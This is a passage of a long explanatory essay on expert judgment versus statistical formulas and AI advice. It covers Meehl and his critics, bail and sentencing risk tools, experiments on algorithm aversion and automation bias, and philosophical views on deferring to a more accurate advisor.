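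Later experience suggests that the losses can be larger than this reply assumes. Wang and colleagues describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the company Epic sold to hundreds of US hospitals. Such tools are usually measured by the chance that they rank a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. The tool's advantage over guessing was therefore at most half what Epic claimed, either because the tool worked less well outside the hospitals where it was developed or because the original figure was too high.

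A tool used in a new place can also rank people correctly by risk while getting the size of the risk wrong. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 places. In some courts that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. A judge who followed the standard cutoffs there would detain far too many people.

The second premise is therefore often true, but it implies that a clinic should test the formula on its own patients. Grove and Meehl point out that this takes little work, because a trainee or clerk can tally hits and misses over a few hundred ordinary cases. The clinicians' predictions need the same test. The objection that the world changes has the same answer, because it is about whether a formula transfers from one period to another.

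### Is it dehumanizing?

Another common objection was moral:

1. Professionals should treat the people in their care as persons.
2. A formula treats a person as a set of numbers.
3. So professionals should not use a formula to decide what happens to someone.

Grove and Meehl argue that how a professional reaches a decision is separate from how she treats the person affected. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because it works best on average can still be kind and tactful. They add that a professional who prefers a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting her own feelings ahead of the other person's welfare. They conclude that using the worse of two methods for serious decisions is unethical.

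Dawes had made a similar argument in 1979 about applicants who complained that a university had rejected them without an interview. He argued that a grade average sums up more than three years of work, and he thought it unethical to assume, without evidence, that a half-hour interview would be a better or fairer basis for the decision.

These replies address accuracy and kindness, but people also want to be able to contest claims about themselves. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against about 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to contest them. Agencies can let people challenge predictions, but Wang and colleagues argue that doing this properly uses up much of the time that automation saves. The moral objection is much stronger against a decision that nobody can appeal than against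 using a formula only for the forecast.

### Holt's defense of clinicians

The psychologist Robert Holt, Meehl's friendly critic for 40 years, made a more careful case for clinical judgment. He argued from 1958 onward that many comparisons used "naive" clinicians, who had not studied what they were trying to predict or learned which evidence was related to it, while the people who built the formulas often had. Holt favored "sophisticated" clinical prediction, in which experts use research to choose and check their evidence but make the final judgment themselves.

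Holt was right that formulas depend on expert work. Someone has to decide what is worth predicting and what to measure, and the success of formulas with equal or even random weights suggests that much of the useful knowledge lies in those choices. His case for leaving the last step to the expert has held up less well. Grove and Meehl point out that a statistician can build into the formula whatever clinicians learn from their mistakes.

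By 1986 Holt had conceded that clinicians who thought they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer were foolish and at times unethical. His remaining complaint was that Meehl kept "charging through what looks to me like an open door". Holt had wanted to change the focus of the debate, and much of clinicians' work does fall outside the comparison Meehl set up.

### Explanations for the resistance

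If most of the objections were weak, something else must explain why so many capable people accepted them. Meehl listed seven factors in 1986, and his 1996 article with Grove discusses six:

- Fear for jobs. If two social workers with a formula can advise a court as well as 20 without one, the other 18 have reason to worry.
- Self-image. Senior law partners would be unhappy to learn that paralegals could predict an appeal court's rulings as well as they could, even if their own jobs were safe.
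- Attachment to theory. Clinicians who have spent years learning a theory do not want to hear that it adds nothing to a table of past cases.
- A belief that statistics dehumanize people.
- A general dislike of computers that compete with human minds.
- Poor education, which Grove and Meehl consider probably the most important. They estimated that no more than about two dozen American psychology departments strongly emphasized scientific proof in their clinical training.

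The 1986 list also included mistaken ideas about ethics. These explanations do not show that anyone's argument is wrong, since a social worker who fears for her job may still have noticed a real flaw in a formula. So Grove and Meehl answered the objections before discussing motives. But they were themselves advocates of formulas, and they offered no tests of the six explanations for why others disagreed with them.

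Later evidence gives some support to education as an explanation. The *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) found that nearly all the relationships among the factors it measured ran through how much the psychologists had discussed the debate in graduate school. But no factor was a strong enough predictor to hold up when the researchers tested it on separate data. A survey also can't show whether the discussion changed people's practice or whether people already open to formulas chose programs that discussed them. Meijer and colleagues add that some clinicians in one survey gave contradictory answers, which suggests that they did not understand what a mechanical method was.

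Overconfidence is another likely cause. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons's remark that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". There is good evidence that professionals get late and one-sided feedback, which would let this habit go uncorrected, but it is less certain how much the habit leads them to reject formulas. The psychologist Scott Highhouse has traced reliance on intuition in hiring to the related beliefs that almost perfect prediction is possible and that experience makes people better at it. A manager who believes both will see a formula's known error rate as a defect, even though his own may be higher.

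Dawes described how confidence in expert judgment survives contrary evidence. A defender claims that the best clinicians would beat the formula, then that they would if they had feedback, then that they would if they had the right kind of feedback. Dawes called this the "vacuum argument" because each claim relies on evidence that nobody has collected. Researchers have since tested some causes of distrust directly in laboratory experiments, but fieldwork in courts shows that professionals can also ignore a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

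### A tool that judges had no use for

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool, which courts began using in 2020. The tool adds up points for age, gender, past convictions and similar facts to estimate the risk that a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges in five counties and found that only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision. Five of the 15 called it "useless" or "worthless".

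The tool didn't show judges a forecast, so they weren't rejecting one. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool, most of them hostile and many concerned with racial bias. The commission removed the most disputed features one by one. In the final version, judges see "Additional Information" if a defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing, and it doesn't reveal whether the risk is low or high.

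None of the judges wanted to change how often they ordered these reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. A report could take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep him in jail longer. Some judges didn't know where on the sentencing form to find the tool's output. One couldn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview.

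Some judges did show pride or distrust. About half worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges don't like being told what to do, but didn't include themselves. Seven thought their own sentencing was better than other judges'. Yet a small majority supported risk tools at some stage of the legal process. Four strongly advocated other tools, but only one of them regularly consulted this one, which a general distrust of algorithms can't explain.

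Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and those who did probably knew more about risk tools than most judges. The commission's data also show no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss counts the case, along with studies from other states that found little effect, as part of an argument for abolishing such tools. Pennsylvania adds little to that argument, because judges there couldn't see the tool's prediction, and we can't infer what they would have done if they could.

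### Blame and elections

Judges also have to think about what will happen to them if a decision goes wrong. People can see the mistake when someone a judge released commits a crime, but they can't know whether someone the judge detained would have behaved well.

Albright builds a model of bail decisions on this difference. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 15 percent chance of misconduct if released without money bail, and counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10 units. The expected loss from leniency is 1.5. Money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 2, so its expected loss is 1 and she sets money bail. If an official recommendation to be lenient let her share the blame, reducing it to 6 units, the expected loss from leniency would fall to 0.9. She would then choose leniency, although her forecast would still be 15 percent.

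Kentucky judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a law added a recommendation against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges then became more lenient, which suggests that recommendations influence decisions even when they add no new information. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors, a group whose low risk was already obvious.

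Albright did not measure blame directly, and judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted. They still rejected the advice in many cases. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. But about 90 percent of cases qualified for leniency under the new recommendation, and judges had previously been lenient in only 32 percent. A cutoff of 4 points on the state's risk scale would have matched their existing practice, but the state set it at 14. A judge could accept every risk score and still think the cutoff was too lenient, so we can't treat all of these refusals as distrust of the algorithm.

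Elections also change how much a mistake can hurt a judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 38,953 bail cases heard by 55 judges, 17 of whom faced reelection in 2017. The judges released 67 percent of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Just before the election, those on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and soon afterward they returned to their usual behavior. The study found little change in misconduct.

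Seventeen judges are a small group, but the timing is hard to explain by their opinion of the algorithm's accuracy, because an election gives them no reason to change that opinion. A judge who releases someone against official advice is easy for an opponent to attack. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to follow an algorithm or to ignore it, whether or not they think it predicts better than they do.

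### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues argue more broadly against "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They examined eight prominent systems, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each.

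An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a college can offer tutoring to one of two students. The first has an 80 percent chance of dropping out because she is moving to another city, and tutoring would not change that. The second has a 50 percent chance because he is struggling with his courses, and tutoring would reduce it to 20 percent. A program that helps whoever has the higher risk would waste the tutoring on the first student, even though its predictions are accurate.

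Some clinicians objected that they wanted to change behavior rather than predict it. Grove and Meehl replied that choosing a treatment requires a prediction. They were right, but most risk scores don't predict what each treatment would do. In one case, an algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to the hospital. These patients did well because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, so a hospital that treated them as low-risk and gave them less care could have seriously harmed them.

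A system may predict something easy to measure instead of what matters. ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients who need extra medical help, predicted the cost of their care. Patients with poor access to doctors can have low costs even when they are very ill. A nurse who disregarded such a patient's low score could be right about his needs even if the tool had predicted his costs accurately.

Some tools are not especially accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk tool. A simple formula using two facts also did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. A judge can reasonably doubt a tool's accuracy until she is shown its results.

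Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them. Grove and Meehl put the burden of proof on the professional who uses a less accurate method. Neither side seems justified in exempting its preferred method from that burden. Human judges also predict arrests when they mean to predict crimes, and they rarely know what their decisions cause. A court that rejects a flawed tool still has to decide each case, and the alternative may have the same flaws with no record that would reveal them.

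### How much of the resistance was error?

Professionals who claimed to predict better than a tested rule were mostly mistaken, but their claim was easier to justify when there was less evidence against it. In 1954, with about 20 studies available, a clinician could reasonably have suspected that her own field was different. By 1996, with 136 studies and no clear area in which experts did better, she would have needed evidence. Many professionals could have collected it with little effort by scoring their own predictions. Declining to do so is harder to defend than any particular objection to formulas, because the results would have supported them if they were right.

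In about half the studies, professionals and statistical predictors were nearly tied, so a professional who kept using her own judgment lost little accuracy, though she may have wasted time and money. In other studies, including the one of bail decisions by Angelova and colleagues, people made the results clearly worse by overriding the predictions.

Some resistance was reasonable. Pennsylvania's judges had little reason to consult a label with no usable information, and a clinic was right to want local results before trusting a formula from elsewhere. Professionals were also right to object when a tool predicted the wrong outcome or when a decision gave people no chance to respond.

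Fear of blame can also lead professionals to override a forecast. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant to protect her career may understand the odds, and the defendant stays in jail because of her caution. More evidence of the tool's accuracy would not change her decision. A court that wants her to use the forecast has to change what happens to her when a reasonable release turns out badly.

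## Trusting machine advice too little and too much

Laboratory experiments can test whether people turn down a better predictor even when a bad forecast would lose them only a small payment rather than an election. Many do, but in other experiments people follow a machine even when they could have seen that it was wrong.

Algorithm aversion, in the strict sense, means preferring human judgment to an algorithm despite evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which is better. A patient who chooses a doctor over an unfamiliar program may be choosing badly, but she shows at most a soft form because she has seen no evidence that the program is more accurate.

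### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well real MBA students had done, based on eight facts from each student's application. A statistical model used the same facts. Before making 10 forecasts, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast that fell within five percentiles of the truth.

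Before choosing, one group forecast the results of 15 students and saw how accurate their forecasts were. A second group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The model was better, since its forecasts correlated .53 with the results and people's only .16. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't.

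The result was the same when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

Only people who saw both sets of forecasts had the evidence that the strict definition requires. Across the five studies, 610 of these 741 people saw the model do better. In the four studies that allow the comparison, even people who had seen the model do better chose it less often than those who had not seen it perform, though in one study the difference could be due to chance.

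People who saw only the model's forecasts had some reason to lose confidence in it. In the airline task, participants with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17, but the true figures were 6 and 2. Their mistake was to forgive human errors more readily. In all four studies, people lost confidence in the model after seeing it perform, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

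### A little control over the answer

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. The 288 participants predicted students' results on a math test and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Thirty-two percent chose to use the model's forecasts when they could not change them, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

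In a second study, with 816 people, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered:

| Permitted change (percentiles) | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 | 71% | 5.0 |

Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate, but only because more of them used the model. The experiment doesn't show that their adjustments improved the forecasts, and earlier research found that such adjustments often make forecasts less accurate. These participants knew the model's average error but not their own, so those who refused to use it showed the soft form of aversion.

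### Algorithm appreciation

People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer it to a human advisor. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. Half read that the advice was the average of other people's guesses. The other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

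The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If someone guesses 143 pounds, hears advice of 163 and changes their guess to 153, they have moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 50 percent. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45 percent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent when they thought it came from people. Algorithmic advice also had more influence when people predicted the rank of pop songs (37 percent versus 21 percent) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38 percent versus 26 percent). When 119 academic researchers tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment, on average they expected human advice to have more influence.

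Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task, but had people choose before seeing any forecasts. Eighty-eight percent chose the model over another participant's forecast, compared with 66 percent who chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. The result is consistent with the 2015 studies, in which people who had seen no forecasts also chose the model at least as often as the human.

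People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, 671 people got advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's guesses. The most accurate policy is to move about halfway toward the stranger's guess and all the way to the algorithm's. People moved 24 percent of the way toward the stranger's guess and 34 percent toward the algorithm's, so they fell much further short of the best policy with the algorithm.

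Experts responded differently from the public in a study where 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public estimated the same man's weight and forecast three events. The public relied more on the algorithm's advice than on human advice, while the professionals relied little on either. The professionals resisted advice in general, although *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites the study as evidence that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts.

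The professionals also forecast less accurately than the public when the advice came from the algorithm. This is weak evidence that ignoring the advice was a mistake, because there were only three events and the advice was poor. It gave a 12 percent chance to sanctions that a government later imposed. The advice averaged 0.68 on the version of the Brier score used here, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.50.

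### Why the experiments disagree

Whether people seem to distrust algorithms depends partly on who the human alternative is. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, movies and jokes, and followed a doctor's advice to have an operation more often than a computer's. These choices may be reasonable, because a friend may know what someone finds funny and a doctor may give better advice than the computer.

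People also avoid algorithms more often when a decision has more serious consequences, as Spiwoks found in a 2023 experiment. Other experiments have produced both aversion and appreciation just by changing how they described the human and the algorithm. The airline model was described as "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", which probably helped its popularity.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies meant to reconcile these findings. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for a personalized answer. Otherwise they preferred a human, by about half a standard deviation. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average resistance to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper describes consumer resistance as dependent on context, quick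 to change and often an artifact of how researchers study it.

Both meta-analyses are about attitudes to AI, but whether people trust an AI too much or too little also depends on how good it is. Someone who dislikes an inaccurate tool may be trusting it the right amount.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias, the opposite error, is following a machine's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a doctor might call a heart normal because a program did, despite an audible murmur.

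*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Participants read that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations in advance so that it was right for nine of the first 10 recordings, six of the next 10, five of the third 10 and none of the last 10.

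Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to listen and give their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the recommendation. Researchers call this second procedure "cognitive forcing", because it makes people think about a case before a machine can influence them.

Participants classified 81 percent of the first 10 recordings correctly, but only 58 percent of the last 10, where every AI recommendation was wrong. They agreed with the AI on the other 42 percent. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop, because one group answered before seeing each recommendation, and those initial answers did not get significantly worse. Participants would have made some of the errors anyway. But the group that answered first did worse after seeing the advice, so its members must have given up some correct answers.

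Only six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked about changes. Their average trust in it fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while its accuracy fell from 90 percent to zero.

The experiment was hard on participants in some ways. Real systems rarely fail this completely, and participants had no patient to examine. In the last 10 cases, the sound and the picture came from different recordings. This was meant as a further warning, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The claim of 96 percent accuracy gave participants a good reason to defer when they were unsure, and nobody told them which answers had been wrong.

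In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 223 people online who said they were physicians and gave each one 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second.

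| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
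| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians left 44 percent of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, which resulted in about seven fewer recoveries for every 30 patients. In the second, they rated a useless drug moderately effective and still thought it worked better for patients with the favorable label.

Physicians who followed the labels produced misleading evidence for themselves. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the 30 others. At a recovery rate of 70 percent, that physician would see about 16 of the treated "highly sensitive" patients recover, and 8 of the others treated. Someone who remembers successes but doesn't compare rates will conclude that the labels were right. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients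 untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This justifies the physicians' early treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

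The experiments also don't show that people give labels more weight because they come from an AI, since no group saw the same labels from a human source. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, without presenting the labels as coming from an AI.

### How one person can make both mistakes

The participants in the heart-sound study also trusted the AI too little at first. They were right 81 percent of the time in the first 10 cases, but would have been right 90 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They must have rejected between about a tenth and a fifth of the correct advice in those cases, yet they later accepted a good deal of wrong advice.

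People trust machine advice both too little and too much partly because they judge it by whether it agrees with their own opinion. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who reject correct AI suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that match it. Suppose a doctor's first impressions are right 70 percent of the time and she accepts advice only when it agrees with them. She will be right 70 percent of the time however accurate the AI is, and the same policy can lead her both to reject correct advice and to accept wrong advice.

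How easily people can see a system's errors probably also affects how much they trust it. They may trust a good system too little when its errors are obvious and a bad one too much when its errors are hidden. In the 2015 forecasting studies, each of the model's forecasts appeared next to the true result, so people could see every error. The doctors listening to heart sounds never learned the right answers. The physicians treating fictitious patients saw who recovered, but they could have discovered that a label was wrong only by comparing recovery rates across four groups of patients.

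Self-doubt can add to the second problem. Doctors in the group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were less confident in those first answers as the AI got worse, even though the answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves rather than the AI when the two disagreed.

### Willingness and discernment

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it:

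| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Too little reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Too much reliance | Correct rejection |

Willingness is how often someone follows advice overall. Discernment is how much more often they follow right advice than wrong advice. Appropriate reliance requires discernment, which a person can lack even if they follow advice at the right rate overall.

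Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The table shows three ways of using it.

| | Follow everything | Follow 80 at random | Follow 80 with discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80 | 64 | 74 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Correct in the end | 80 | 68 | 88 |

The person who follows 80 answers at random does so because he knows the AI is right exactly 80 percent of the time. A survey of his trust would show no problem. But he follows 80 percent of both the right and the wrong advice, so he gets 12 fewer answers right than if he had followed all of it. The person with discernment follows the AI just as often, but accepts 93 percent of the right advice and only 30 percent of the wrong advice.

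If both of these people followed all of the AI's advice, each would get 80 answers right, up from 68 for him and down from 88 for her. We therefore can't tell whether trusting the AI more would help someone until we know how well they can spot its errors.

People's ability to tell good advice from bad also depends on the evidence they have. If a usually reliable system makes an error that a user has no way to see, the user acts reasonably in following it. Researchers therefore can't measure poor judgment just by counting how often people follow wrong advice. A fair test has to give people some way to detect the errors.

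### Remedies that raise trust

Most remedies for algorithm aversion try to make people more willing to use algorithms. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments and found that such remedies reduced aversion by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. The methods they consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

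Another method addresses the common belief, found in the 2015 studies, that humans are better than a model at learning from mistakes. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,167 people, who used algorithms more when a label described the algorithms as learning.

None of these methods helps people judge whether a particular answer is right, so they could increase trust in a bad algorithm as easily as in a good one. Letting people adjust the output by at most two percentiles stops them from making a good forecast much worse, but also from correcting a bad one. These remedies make sense only after someone has established that the algorithm is better than its users.

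### Remedies that should improve discernment

Explanations might help people both trust good advice and catch errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) notes that aversion arises partly because people often find algorithms hard to understand, even when they lead to better outcomes. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" to reduce automation bias.

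Explanations may do little to protect people from bad advice. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, an article on a company website, describes an experiment in which hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased AI to diagnose the cause of patients' acute breathing problems. The AI lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points even though it came with explanations.

Many language models now show users some of the text they generate before the final answer, or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this visible reasoning encourages people to defer to the model but doesn't really explain its answer. They cite studies in which the text did not reflect how the model reached its answer, and one in which explanations with random content still raised trust. They would discourage people from asking models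 for their reasons at all.

Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and this recommendation goes too far. A reader can check a calculation or a quoted document even if the text doesn't describe what happened inside the model. But people may not check. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Visible reasoning should help readers who can test the steps and take the time to do so, but for others it may only make the answer more persuasive.

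A confidence display could show people where to use their own judgment. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and it accurately marks 60 of its answers as "95 percent sure" and the other 40 as "58 percent sure". It will be right in about 57 of the first group and 23 of the second. A doctor who would be right in 28 of the 40 less certain cases could accept the AI's confident answers, decide the rest herself and get about 85 right.

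This works only if the stated confidence is accurate and the doctor is better than the AI in the uncertain cases. A malfunction can make the confidence figures wrong as well as the answers. Schlicker and colleagues propose uncertainty indicators to help doctors notice errors, but did not test any.

In one study, participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last 10 cases, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that answering first is harmful. But it also provides no evidence that forming an opinion first protects people from bad advice.

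Showing the advice early can help when the advice is good. In the math-test experiment, people who saw the model's forecasts before making their own differed from them by about 8 percentiles on average. The difference was about 19 for people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's and had to choose between the two. The group that saw the model's forecasts first was more accurate and made fewer very large errors. But answering before seeing the advice may help doctors keep their skills, and it leaves a record of how well they do without the machine.

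Outcome feedback, seemingly the most direct remedy, has failed in both directions. People in the 2015 studies turned against a better model after seeing outcomes, and in 2026 outcomes did not lead physicians to reject meaningless labels. In both cases, people saw results one at a time and had to remember the tally themselves. A running table of recovery rates with and without the drug for each label would have made the pattern much easier to see. Vinas and colleagues did not test whether physicians would have believed such a table. It would also have needed enough untreated patients in each group, and physicians who follow the labels closely leave few "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

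## What it is rational to do when an advisor is more accurate than you

Even with a clear table of results, people would still have to decide how much to defer to a more accurate advisor. Suppose a doctor learns from such a table that an AI diagnoses a certain disease correctly more often than she does. She examines a patient and concludes that he is healthy, but the AI diagnoses him with the disease. She could adopt the AI's answer outright, or treat it as strong evidence and still give her own opinion some weight. Philosophers have debated this choice at length, mostly with human experts in mind.

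The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for adopting the advisor's answer outright, a view called preemption. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that Zagzebski modeled it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it. She doesn't weigh her hurry against the price of a ticket. Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should likewise replace a person's own reasons. The person still has those reasons, but they no longer count toward what she should believe.

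On this view, you may treat another person as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that she considers even thermometers and GPS systems authorities in this sense.

Lackey defends the total-evidence view, on which an expert's opinion is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She compares experts to expert witnesses at a trial. Jurors hear experts from both sides and decide on all the evidence, and they would have little to do if they simply had to believe an expert. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes several critics of Zagzebski, himself among them, who take a middle position. They accept preemption in some circumstances, such as when a person has no idea of the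 answer and knows the authority to be highly reliable.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total-evidence view to AI. He thinks people should defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
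- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

If none of these applies, the user adopts the AI's answer regardless of what she thought, so in practice Lange's rule is close to preemption with exceptions. Preemptionists allow exceptions too. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann says an expert's judgment replaces a layperson's reasons only if the layperson has no reason to think she has relevant evidence the expert lacks. Despite their labels, the two sides therefore disagree less about what to do in ordinary cases than about what counts as an exception and how confident to be.

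### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption has four steps:

1. In a certain range of cases, the authority is right more often than I am.
2. When I follow the authority in these cases, I am right as often as it is.
3. When I let my own reasons win and go against it, I am right less often than it is.
4. So I can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the doctor in 700, and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree in 340 cases, and the AI will be right in 270 of those. If she always follows the AI, she will be right 900 times. If she follows her own opinion in half of the disagreements, and picks which ones no better than chance, she will be right only 800 times.

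Raz assumed that a person who goes against the authority makes mistakes at her usual rate. But the doctor in this example is right in 70 percent of all cases and in only 21 percent of those where she and the AI disagree.

Zagzebski also cites experimental evidence, which Lackey describes. A light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

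Lackey objects that other policies would do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when you are certain it is wrong. That exception helps only people whose certainty is a good guide to the authority's mistakes. Most of the bail judges, for example, made the results worse when they overrode an algorithm.

Another of her objections is harder to answer. The argument shows at most that people should reach the authority's answer, and they can do that without setting their own reasons aside. If the doctor weighs her opinion against the AI's and the AI's always outweighs it, she will still be right 900 times.

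She can also use her own opinion to judge how confident to be. When she and the AI agree, they are right in 630 of 660 cases, or 95 percent. When they disagree, the AI is right 79 percent of the time. A doctor who ignored her own opinion would be 90 percent confident either way, which gives a Brier score of 0.090, compared with 0.084 for a doctor who adjusted her confidence. If an operation is worthwhile only when the diagnosis is at least 85 percent certain, she should go ahead when they agree and order another test when they don't.

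This advantage depends on the doctor's errors being at least partly independent of the AI's. If her opinion were only a less reliable copy of the AI's answer, she would learn nothing from their agreement.

### Matching an expert's probability

Many advisors give a probability instead of a yes or no. Deferring completely to such an expert means following this rule, where *H* is any claim in the expert's field:

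*P*(*H* | the expert's probability for *H* is *x*) = *x*

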